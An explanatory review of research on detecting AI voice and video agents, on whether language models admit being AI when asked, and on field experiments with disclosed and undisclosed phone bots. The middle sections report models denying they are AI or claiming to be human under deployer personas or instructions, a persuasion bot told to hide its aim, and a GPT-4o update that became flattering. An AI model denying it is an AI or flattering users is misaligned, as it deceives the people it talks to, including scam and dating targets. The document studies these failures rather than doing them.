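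People can detect synthetic speech even in short clips. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) used turns with a median of only 14 words. Actors improvised as customer-service staff, and six commercial text-to-speech systems then spoke the same words. All the audio passed through a simulated phone line. Listeners heard a customer's question followed by both versions of the reply, and picked the synthetic voice as the more human in only 19% of trials, which is a d′ of about 1.2 on the scale for single judgments. Comparing two versions of the same words made the task easier than it would be on a real call, but the result shows that even a few seconds of spontaneous speech contain something that the synthetic versions lacked. Similarly, listeners in *Human or Machine?* were no more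 accurate with the longer recordings than with the shorter ones.

Cloned voices are also hard to tell from real ones. The psychologist Nadine Lavan and colleagues played people 80 voice samples, half real and half synthetic, including clones of the real speakers. According to Briefly's *Humans flunk the Turing test for voices as bots get chattier*, listeners did little better than chance at telling the clones from the recordings. This test resembles a fraud that begins with a short message in a relative's voice more closely than any test of conversation does.

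### Live video calls

On a video call, people can also watch the bot's face. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, paid 200 people to join a video call with what the instructions called a "study representative". The representative was a stock avatar from Tavus or HeyGen, with a synthetic voice and a language model instructed to pose as human. Participants chatted with it, did a mock job interview, planned a party or made up a story, and were asked to stay for at least ten minutes. Nobody told them beforehand that the representative was a bot.

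Afterwards, 80.5% of them said they had realised within ten seconds, and another 13% within thirty. Two people (1%) said they had never realised.

These figures probably exaggerate how quickly people knew. The researchers first told participants that they had been talking to an AI system and then asked, "How long did it take you to realize". The question included "if at all", and there was an answer for those who hadn't realised, but the wording still implied that most people would have. Choosing that answer also meant admitting to having been fooled. People are also poor at remembering how long something took. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the cues were there "from the very beginning". A better design would have asked participants who they thought they had been talking to before telling them the answer.

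There was also no human representative for comparison, so nobody can calculate d′. Some people might have decided within ten seconds that a stiff human stranger on a bad connection was AI.

Even so, the question's wording probably doesn't explain the whole result. Participants described specific faults, such as teeth that warped and stretched during speech. *Nearly half of test subjects mistook Tavus' AI video avatar* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Tavus got a similar figure in its own tests, where earlier systems passed for real people only about 2% of the time.

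The bots took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, about fifteen times the usual gap in face-to-face English conversation. Yet delays made up only 6.6% of the cues that participants mentioned, less than unnatural movement (18.0%), the voice (16.1%) or facial expressions (11.3%). This may be because the bot spoke first and had been instructed to give a greeting that would take well over ten seconds to say. Most people who realised within ten seconds that they were talking to a bot would have done so before it had to reply to anything, so they must have relied on its face, voice and opening words. One of them did complain that the call was "super laggy", which suggests either that the picture lagged from the start or that later annoyance affected the person's memory of the call. People are also used to delays on video calls and may blame the connection.

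Participants gave the voice the highest ratings for realism overall, although the content of the conversation received the most "very realistic" ratings. The picture received the most unfavourable ratings. One text detector worked fairly well on transcripts of the calls, but the software for detecting synthetic voices and faces did poorly. A video service that wanted to warn users automatically would therefore have done better to analyse the words than the sound or the picture.

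### Cues that engineers can remove

The evidence on video was out of date within months. Tavus, which had supplied half of the avatars in that study, introduced a new model in October 2026. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, 48% of people who talked to the new model on a live call took it for a human. The calls lasted only a minute, but that can't explain much of the change, since 95.5% of participants in the earlier study said they had realised within a minute that they were talking to an avatar.

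A 48% pass rate doesn't show that people were guessing. Their d′ would be about 1.2 if they accepted 87% of real people as human, as the English listeners in the speech test did, and about 0.5 if they accepted 67%, as the interrogators in the 2024 text test did. Either way, about half of the callers would have needed a notice to know what they were talking to, whereas almost none of the earlier participants said they did.

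Reply delay looks like another temporary cue. The avatars in the study by Barrington and colleagues passed each turn through speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, and the delays added up. Full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, avoid much of the wait. In a comparison in *Context Spanning* (2026), average delays ranged from 0.064 to 1.3 seconds, a range that includes the human gap of about 0.25 seconds. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists longer delays on another benchmark, with 1.9 seconds for Ultravox and 3.1 for Grok. People may therefore still be able to identify some bots by their long pauses, but they can't take a quick reply as evidence that the speaker is human.

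Engineers are also working on the small sounds that listeners make, such as "mm-hm". These are hard to time, because a murmur at the wrong moment sounds like an attempt to interrupt. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) reports on a model trained to place them, whose results people rated against human and random placement. The payments company Block has gone further with Dessa, a voice model that it trained only on recorded human conversation. Croucher (2026) writes in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that Dessa laughs in mid-sentence, interrupts, and murmurs along while the other person talks. Block has only shown it in a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations, which don't show how well it would do on an ordinary call. But breaths, laughs and stumbles are much of what the 2025 systems lacked and much of what the scam-call listeners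 took as proof of a human.

Some faults appear only over a longer conversation. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that models now respond at conversational speed, but that a model's voice can drift until it sounds like a different person. That too looks like an engineering problem. Flattery and stiff phrasing may be easier to remove, since persona prompts already change how bots write and deployers could give spoken bots similar instructions.

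However, companies may not want to remove every cue that a voice is synthetic. Girard and colleagues asked a second group of listeners which speaker they would rather talk to. This group chose the synthetic voice over the actor in 36% of trials, nearly twice as often as the first group had judged it more human. They chose the most popular system, Cartesia, 49% of the time. Listeners also preferred voices with more varied pitch, although this did not make a voice seem more human. A company that tunes its bot to please customers could therefore produce one that many of them recognise as a bot, whereas a fraudster has a strong reason to make a bot sound human.

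These improvements matter most in phone calls, where there is no face to give the bot away. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,300 American adults discussed politics by phone with AI callers, so live tests on that scale are feasible. The experiment measured persuasion, but a similar one could include human callers and ask people afterwards, before telling them anything, whether they thought they had been talking to a human or a bot.

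## Whether bots admit to being bots when asked

People who can't tell whether they are talking to a bot can ask it, but this helps only if the bot answers truthfully. Many models don't once a deployer has given them a role. As a remedy, Gausen and colleagues propose a model that always answers this question truthfully, which they call "disclosure by design".

### Identity and role

The proposal distinguishes questions about a bot's identity, such as "Are you human?", from questions about its role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" A bot can't truthfully say yes to the first, but it can say yes to the second without denying that it is AI. Gausen and colleagues also treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role, because a bot can take on a gender as part of a character. Identity questions require a plain answer, so a bot that changes the subject has failed. If a bot is playing a wizard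 and the user breaks off to check that it is still an AI, it should step out of the role, confirm that it is and offer to carry on.

A model given a human character often can't determine whether the user knows the character is fictional. The user may have chosen the character in a companion app, or may be a stranger whom the deployer wants to fool. The proposed rule doesn't require the model to determine which. If the user already knew, a truthful answer interrupts the story for a sentence or two, which is a much smaller harm than deceiving someone who didn't know.

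### Why labels and watermarks are not enough

Gausen and colleagues want bots to answer truthfully when asked if they are bots, in addition to being labelled. Their main complaint is that labels depend on the deployer, and even an honest company may forget one when the same bot runs on its website, its phone line and other firms' apps. In January 2026 the labels on the Claude and Character.AI websites were in small print. Gausen and colleagues suggest this may be deliberate, because a small label technically meets a transparency requirement without disturbing users who want immersion.

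A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into generated text or sound so that software can recognise it later. To check for one, people have to know that the software exists, have access to it and understand the result. Checking streamed audio during a call is also an unsolved problem, because it has to be fast and uses a lot of computing power. Watermarks are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious call afterwards than for deciding whether to trust the caller.

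Gausen and colleagues prefer models that recognise when someone is asking whether they are a bot, however the question is worded. A fixed phrase that makes every bot identify itself would be simpler to build and test, but they rejected it because people would have to learn the phrase, developers around the world would have to agree on one, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know what to target.

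### The evaluation of six models

Gausen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Hume's EVI whether they were bots, using 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a chatbot?" They combined each version with 35 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, which users normally don't see. They ran every combination ten times, for 7,000 text cases per model. They also put the questions to GPT-4o and EVI aloud, in six synthetic voices.

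As plain assistants, most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AI when asked, but EVI did so much less often. Most disclosed less than 50% of the time when the system prompt gave them a simple human role, which could be just a name, an age and a sex. Telling them to stay in character lowered the rate further. When the deployer forbade disclosure, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of text cases.

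Gausen and colleagues then added a line to the prompt that required GPT-4o and EVI to say they were AI when asked. Disclosure rates still stayed below 25%, and were often zero, when the rest of the prompt forbade disclosure. The researchers conclude that developers need to build this behaviour into their models, for example by rewarding truthful answers during training or by training models against prompts designed to suppress such answers. The aim is to let deployers change a model's tone or expertise but not its answer when asked whether it is an AI.

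The 7,000 cases covered a limited range. All the human roles were versions of five invented people, all the questions were in English, and each conversation was one question and one answer. Other characters could easily have produced different percentages, but they are unlikely to have reversed such a large drop.

### How people actually ask

The 20 questions in that evaluation were machine-generated, and real users may ask differently. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from the same institute, began with a survey of 503 British adults. About 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service.

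The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios in five languages. In one, a charity worker called Charlie texts from an unknown number and replies almost instantly to every hesitation. Participants wrote or spoke what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether the other party was human.

| What people did | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Asked directly ("Are you human or an AI chatbot?") | 31% |
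| Asked about the partner's life or background ("Are you married?") | 18% |
| Asked for something a bot might be unable to do ("Can we video call?") | 11% |
| Tried a known weakness of AI systems | 3% |
| Did not try to identify the partner | 37% |

The last group is large partly because some people misunderstood the task. Others asked where the caller got their number or ended the conversation. Direct questions were especially rare in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match.

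The second row is a problem for the proposal by Gausen and colleagues, which doesn't require bots to disclose what they are when a question only implies a human life, such as "What was your childhood like?" or "How many cats do you have?" That exemption is sensible in role-play, but someone who suspects that an online date is a bot may ask this kind of question to find out. A bot that claimed to have two cats would mislead them without breaking the rule.

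### How models answer

In its main test, *RealityTest* asked 17 text models only the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer-service representative, with no instruction to reveal or hide that it was AI. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with an average of about 38%. Among six models that accept speech, the rates ranged from 10% to 57%.

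Disclosure rates varied widely by setting. Text models admitted to being bots in 72% of cases when their role was to collect information, 61% when they were companions and 40% in customer service. The rates were lowest where deception could do people the most harm, at 23% in financial scam scenarios and 17% in dating.

The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model (26% against 18% in text). Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Some of these questions may not have tested honesty, because the researchers counted requests to speak to a real person as direct questions. A bank's bot that responds by offering to transfer the customer has neither disclosed that it is a bot nor lied. The researchers also used each question in every scenario, including those it wasn't written for, so some questions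 may have fitted badly.

Such cases can't explain most of the failures. In 35% of all the answers the researchers graded, the bot claimed outright to be human, and another 20% were evasive or unclear.

The researchers ran further tests in English on the three best text models and the three best speech models. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75–91% of cases when given no role, 52–78% when given a role, and 3–27% when the deployer forbade it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from almost 90% with no role to below 5% after a single sentence forbidding disclosure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, likewise found that major vendors' models denied being AI even when prompted to disclose.

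Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more often in one scenario and much less often in another. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text in the evaluation by Gausen and colleagues, but all four models that the later study tested in both forms disclosed slightly less often in speech. The later study used different questions for speech and text, which may explain part of that drop.

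### Whether newer models do better

In the three families where an older and a newer model are easiest to compare, the newer one disclosed more often.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 13% | GPT-5.1: 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 52% | Claude Opus 4.6: 66% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 31% |

Newer models aren't always more likely to disclose that they are bots. Opus 4.6 is newer and larger than Haiku 4.5 but disclosed much less often, and Google's newer model still failed to disclose in more than two-thirds of cases. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, several generations after GPT-5.1, and the older models' scores are a poor guide to how it would answer.

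Old models can also remain in use after a developer removes them from its own product. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time for outside developers who build on its models. Someone who contacts a company's bot usually can't tell which model it uses or how old that model is.

### What developers' own rules require

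In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*), even while playing another AI persona.

The word "sincerely" makes this rule different from the one Gausen and colleagues propose, which would have a model disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks if it is human. Anthropic's wording makes an exception for a user who asks as part of a story, but the model then has to judge whether the user means the question. It could misjudge this, especially when the deployer's prompt frames the whole conversation as fiction. Gausen and colleagues' version is easier to test because it depends only on the question.

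Opus 4.6's results suggest that a deployer can override Anthropic's rule in practice. Some of its failures may have been evasions instead of denials, so the figures don't measure breaches exactly. But the question writers were trying to find out what they were talking to, which is the situation the rule covers. Similar gaps occur with other rules and at other companies. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' written specifications and their models' behaviour. Its examples include an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules discouraged this.

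OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and the October 2026 revision groups them under five values, including honesty and transparency. When another company deploys the bot, a rule's effect also depends on whether it outranks that company's instructions. OpenAI introduced its current order of authority in September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule, but developers and users can override a guideline. A rule against bots denying that they are AI would therefore protect people from a deceptive deployer only if OpenAI placed it above the developer level and the model followed it.

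OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also made some commitments only for the company's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, including openness about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. But people who encounter the same model under another company's name need a truthful answer most.

### Objections and replies

Gausen and colleagues accept that disclosure on request can't directly help people who suspect nothing, but they hope public campaigns could make asking a habit. The survey of British adults gives some support to this, since most respondents had already had a reason to ask.

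But people who suspect a bot often don't ask directly. In the scenarios, 31% of responses were direct questions, and the text models admitted to being bots in response to such questions 38% of the time on average. Multiplying the two suggests that only about 12% of people who were actively trying to find out would ask directly and get a clear admission on their first attempt. This figure is rough, because people can ask again and an indirect question sometimes exposes a bot too. If every model always answered direct questions truthfully, the figure would rise only to 31%. Any further gain would have to come from people asking more directly or from models disclosing in response to less direct questions.

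Role-play users may object that a truthful answer spoils the immersion they came for. Gausen and colleagues reply that a bot would disclose only when the user asked, and could then return to the story. This is less intrusive than a notice every few hours. Some cases will still be awkward, such as a science-fiction game in which one character asks another whether it is human. Models playing companions already disclosed in 61% of cases, more often than models in customer service, so the proposal would probably change less for role-play users than for people who contact a company.

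The hardest objection to answer is that deployers can alter some models. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and retrain it. A deployer could train such a model to stop admitting that it is a bot, or remove a filter that enforced the admission. Gausen and colleagues' claim that truthful answers are the one form of disclosure a deployer can't remove unilaterally is therefore too strong for open-weight models. The claim is doubtful even for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the deployer's software usually carries the messages and could replace an admission before the customer saw it.

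The proposal would hinder determined fraudsters more if the behaviour were harder to remove. Neither evaluation measured how hard it is to remove, because the researchers changed only the models' instructions. The proposal is more convincing for ordinary businesses. A company that gives its bot a name and a job may stop it from admitting that it is a bot without meaning to, and would have little reason to retrain a model that told the truth by default.

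## Sales and dispatch calls: when being told changes what people do

The best evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from two field experiments on real business calls, which randomly varied whether a phone bot told people it was a bot. In one, which offered loans, disclosure at the start of the call reduced sales by about four in five. In the other, which offered haulage work to truck drivers, disclosure reduced responses by about one in eight but had no detectable effect on how many drivers were interested in the work.

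### A loan offer by phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The company was offering to renew their loans. The promotion lasted 24 hours, according to Sisodiya (2025) in *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, student coursework on the same data. The calls were highly structured and customers answered within a minute, so a bot built before 2019 had little time to say anything odd.

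The researchers randomly assigned each customer to an inexperienced worker, a proficient worker or one of four versions of the bot. One version never disclosed that it was a bot. The other three disclosed it before the conversation, after it, or only once the customer had decided.

The undisclosed bot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. Telling customers it was a bot before the conversation cut its purchase rate by 79.7%. For every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, the same bot made about 20 when it disclosed first, slightly fewer than the roughly 25 made by inexperienced workers.

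If the notice reduced sales only by informing people, the size of the drop implies that at least four-fifths of the customers who would have bought from the undisclosed bot did not know it was a bot. Some may have known already and reacted to the reminder, but a reminder alone is unlikely to have had such a large effect.

Customers bought significantly more when the disclosure came later. Disclosure after the decision couldn't have affected it, so the useful comparison is with disclosure after the conversation but before the decision. Those customers could still refuse, but they had already heard the whole offer from what they took to be a person. Much of the drop in sales from early disclosure therefore seems to come from changes in the conversation. Calls became much shorter, although according to *Frontiers* people hanging up did not fully explain the fall in purchases.

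Luo and colleagues explain the drop by customers' low opinion of the bot. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Yet an analysis of the recordings found that the undisclosed bot was as good as proficient workers on both counts, so the researchers attribute the reaction to a prejudice against machines. The ratings are weaker evidence than the sales figures. A customer who has just dismissed the bot after a few seconds has little basis for judging its knowledge, and may rate it low to justify the refusal.

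### Dispatch calls to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran their experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches loads with truck drivers. Its bot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route, described a load and asked if they could take it. If a driver asked about the price, the bot said someone would discuss it later.

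The paper came out in January 2026, but the calls took place more than three years earlier, and the bot followed a script. The platform adopted some of the tested features after the experiment. In Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the data on drivers after that change end on 14 December 2022, so the experiment was over by then, at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

The researchers tested disclosure and two kinds of human-like speech: interjections, such as "well", "mm-hmm" and "super", and fillers, such as "so, um" and "that, uh". The plain bot, which used none of these, got a response from about 85% of drivers, and about 35% showed some interest in the load. The table gives the change from those figures in percentage points.

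| Version of the bot | Responses | Interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

The paper reports that disclosure reduced responses by "11%". This is a fall of 11 percentage points, or about 13% of the responses the plain bot got. Drivers could hear the disclosure only after picking up, so a response presumably means the driver said something back.

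Disclosure greatly reduced responses, but the last column shows no detectable drop in interest in the platform's loads. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 4, while a fall as steep as the one in loan sales would have been about 28 points. Among drivers who responded, interest was higher with disclosure, at roughly 49% compared with 42%. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway.

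The wording of the disclosure complicates both results. The plain bot greeted the driver and waited for an answer before it named the company. The disclosed bot introduced itself at once as YunYou's "AI customer service", so some drivers may have been reacting to a customer-service call rather than to AI. Others may not have realised they were talking to a machine, because the Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service" and the bot called itself "the dispatcher" in its next turn.

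### Whether natural speech cancels a notice

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* suggests that human-like speech may counteract the effect of disclosure. A disclosed bot with interjections and fillers got at least as many responses as an undisclosed bot without them. A company that had to start disclosing its bot could add interjections and fillers and get roughly as many responses as before.

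But the speech features did not stop drivers from reacting to the disclosure. To see that, one has to compare the two bots that both had the features. Disclosure lowered the response rate of the human-like bot by 5.5 points, from about 92% to 87%. That is half the loss for the plain bot, but the human-like bot also had fewer non-responding drivers to begin with:

| | Did not respond, undisclosed | Did not respond, disclosed | Ratio |
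|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bot | 15% | 26% | 1.7 |
| Bot with interjections and fillers | 8% | 13% | 1.7 |

In both cases, disclosure raised the number of drivers who didn't respond by about three-quarters. So natural speech had a separate benefit that happened to roughly offset the lost responses, and a company that already uses such speech still loses responses when it discloses.

More human-like speech wasn't always better. Fillers alone raised interest in the load by 6.4 points more than fillers and interjections together, a statistically significant difference.

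Xu and colleagues think the features worked by increasing trust, because drivers also told the bots with fillers more about themselves and their trucks. That is possible, but a bot that hesitates also gives people more time to speak. The researchers didn't ask the drivers whether they thought they were talking to a human, so the experiment can't show whether the features made the bot more pleasant to talk to even when drivers knew it was a machine, or made them forget that it was one. The distinction matters for the laws that restrict human-like design.

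### Why the two effects differ so much

The usual comparison is between an 80% drop in purchases and an 11% drop in responses. Interest in a load is closer to a purchase than a response is, and it showed no detectable drop. The experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference explains the gap in results, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

The drivers risked little by saying yes, because they were only agreeing to hear from someone about a price. They could also judge the load from its route and contents without relying on the caller's expertise. The loan customers were making a financial commitment based on a short conversation. If people think a bot is less knowledgeable, that belief should matter more to the loan customers than to the drivers. The drivers had also registered with a platform that sends them loads, so they had more reason to expect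 an automated call.

Disclosure had no larger effect with the bot that said "um" than with the plain bot, although fewer drivers should have recognised the first without being told. This is evidence against the possibility that disclosure told many drivers nothing new because they had already recognised the plain bot. That explanation would fit the political chat experiment described earlier, in which a label made no detectable difference but nearly everyone already knew.

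Calls from debt collectors suggest that the kind of request matters too. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to a bot for the first few days and others to human callers. The bot's voice was easy to recognise as synthetic, so most borrowers presumably knew what it was without being told. They were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds than borrowers called by a human. But in the first call they answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Those who promised the bot they would pay were also less likely to keep their word.

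Choi and colleagues suggest that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine, or that they mind less if a machine sees them behave badly. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because the bot was also worse at conversation than the humans and the lender had no version of it that passed for a person. Still, knowing that a caller is a bot plausibly matters most when the caller depends on social pressure. The loan seller may have depended on it to some extent, but the dispatcher hardly needed it because it had work to offer.

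### Whether the reaction protected anyone

A lost sale costs the company money, but the customer may be better off without the purchase. Luo argued in INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) that bots benefit consumers because savings on labour make products cheaper. If the loan was a good one, customers who refused it because the caller was a bot lost something useful, and they were wrong to think the bot less competent.

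However, the experiment showed only that the bot was good at selling. It measured whether customers took the loan, not whether they could afford it or later regretted it. A customer who becomes cautious on hearing "I'm a bot" may have the wrong reason but still be right to hesitate about borrowing on the basis of a one-minute call. To find out whether disclosure protected people, researchers would need to know whether it mainly deterred those for whom the loan was a bad idea.

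The results for truck drivers come closer to an answer. Disclosure reduced responses but not interest, so it seems mainly to have let uninterested drivers leave the call sooner, which saved them time and did the platform little harm. The platform also offers each load to about ten drivers, so a refusal seldom leaves the goods without a truck.

Borrowers in arrears did not clearly benefit from resisting the bot, since those who paid later owed late fees and extra interest and risked a worse credit record. A year later, borrowers whom the bot had called first had still repaid slightly less of the overdue amount, even though humans had taken over the calls on the sixth day.

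### Disclosed agents in 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before. They couldn't assign prior use at random, but if that experience caused the difference, the penalty should have shrunk as AI became more familiar. Recent field experiments are consistent with this, although none repeats the original test.

The largest phone experiment covered here concerns job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

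Applicants interviewed by the agent received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by humans, a relative increase of 12%. They were also more likely to start the job and stay for a month. Jabarian and Henkel add in their 2026 version that people hired after an interview with the agent were no less productive.

Recruiters made the offers, so these outcomes reflect the interviews more than the applicants' reaction to a machine. The applicants' own choices are better evidence of that reaction. Five per cent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, but when applicants could choose, 78% picked the agent. People rated the two kinds of interview about equally, except that they found the agent less natural. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the agent (3.30% against 5.98%), so some applicants may have had a reason to prefer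 it.

Five per cent is a small loss compared with four-fifths of sales, but someone who has applied for a job has a strong reason to stay on the line, and someone who answers an unexpected sales call has almost none. *Voice AI in Firms* therefore shows that people will put up with a disclosed bot when they want something from the call, but not that disclosure has stopped reducing sales.

On websites, a bot that is identified as one can now sell as well as human staff. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales agent called Javo, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant", on 100 sites between May and September 2026. On 20 sites that also had human staff to chat with customers, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with Javo made a purchase, booking or similar commitment, compared with 11.20% for the staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo.

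This comparison covers only visitors who sent a message, so it leaves out anyone who saw the word "AI" and closed the window, which is where a disclosure penalty might appear. The comparison with no agent counts every visitor, and there Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10%. So the disclosed agent was clearly better for the sites than no agent, but an undisclosed one might have earned more. Shoppers also expect bots in chat windows, so fewer of them learn anything from a label.

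Disclosure looks much worse in figures from ordinary service calls. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, reports that about 4% of callers abandon calls with humans and nearly 25% abandon calls with a disclosed AI. The figures come from Answering Service Care, a call-answering company that says it analysed more than a million calls. The company says disclosed AI "can spike" the rate to nearly 25%, which sounds more like a peak than an average. The calls were not randomly assigned to humans or AI, and businesses that use AI may differ from those that use people.

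A hang-up rate also means little without a human caller for comparison. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 29 of the 70 people who answered a call from an AI interviewer hung up during the introduction. This may not reflect an aversion to bots, since people often hang up on human survey callers too.

None of these trials compared a modern agent that disclosed that it was a bot with the same agent when it didn't. The penalty for disclosure in unexpected sales calls in 2026 could be far below 80%, but no one has measured it.

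### The incentive to hide a bot

A company that believed the 2019 result would have a reason not to tell customers they were talking to a bot. An undisclosed bot would sell as well as a proficient worker at almost no cost per call, and disclosure would lose the company most of those sales. Luo's university announced the findings under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020). Companies have this incentive even if disclosure now reduces sales much less, because a company that makes millions of calls will notice a loss of a few per cent.

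Competition makes voluntary disclosure harder. A company that discloses bears the whole loss in sales, while rivals that conceal their bots share the benefit of greater trust in calls. A rule that binds all of them would remove this disadvantage. But the more sales a company would lose by disclosing, the more it gains by breaking the rule, so the rule is hardest to enforce where disclosure would change customers' behaviour most.

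A bot that discloses at the end of the call sells better than one that discloses at the start, and it has still technically told the customer. A rule that requires disclosure without saying when would therefore give companies a reason to wait until the bot had made its pitch.

Some businesses conceal their bots. In May 2026 an AI "real estate assistant" calling itself Daniel rang an Australian radio presenter, who took several minutes to realise that it wasn't a person. According to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), the bot did not initially disclose that it was an AI. One call can't show how common this is, and people who never notice that a caller is a bot are less likely to report it.

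Companies can also try to reduce the negative effect of disclosure. YunYou adopted the interjections and fillers after its experiment, and among 572 drivers whom the bot called both before and after the change, responses rose by 6.8 points and interest in loads by 12.4, though other things may also have changed. Another approach is to tell people why a bot is calling. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial with 8,000 customers of a large technology company whose AI agent calls to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining what they gain from dealing with an AI, such as an earlier appointment, and the main outcome is whether customers book an appointment.

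## Political persuasion: when being told changes almost nothing

Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use bots to hold text conversations with voters, and bots are good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and champion debaters argued for the same British policies. The models raised support by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters by about 8. In the most direct test so far, disclosure did not detectably reduce political persuasion, whereas on the loan calls it removed most of the bot's influence.

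### One chatbot, three forms of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran that test in July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. Each of the 1,500 participants rated one of 60 policies, chatted with the bot for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The researchers told the bot to argue like a canvasser, with facts and studies, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They picked policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots fairly persuasive, so that there would be an effect for a label to reduce.

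Everyone talked to the same bot, and only the disclosure on the screen varied. Some people saw no label. Others saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat, which they couldn't skip for ten seconds, and a banner throughout it. For the rest, the card also said the bot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the order not to reveal its aim.

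| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the bot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| People who used a phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced" | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Feeling of having been deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The similarity of the first two columns doesn't by itself show that the label had no effect, because a noisy experiment can miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as too small to matter. They then tested two hypotheses, that the label lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points and that it raised it by at least 3.7 points. If the data contradict both, the true effect probably lies somewhere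 in between. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside the bounds:

−3.7 < −1.97 and 2.08 < 3.7

The estimate in the middle of that interval, 0.06 points, is smaller than the half-point gap in the table because the researchers adjusted for people's initial attitudes.

The 3.7-point bound was rather generous, since a label that lowered persuasion by that much would have removed more than a quarter of the bot's influence, which many regulators would welcome. But the interval is tighter than the bound, and makes a reduction of more than about two points, or a sixth of the bot's influence, unlikely. The label also had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt toward the bot or how manipulative they found it, though nearly all of them recalled the label afterwards.

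### Why the label had so little to add

Nearly everyone recognised the bot without a label, so the experiment can't show how voters would react to learning that someone they took for a human campaigner was a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the bot's polished, fact-filled replies gave it away. That style is also much of what makes such bots persuasive. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

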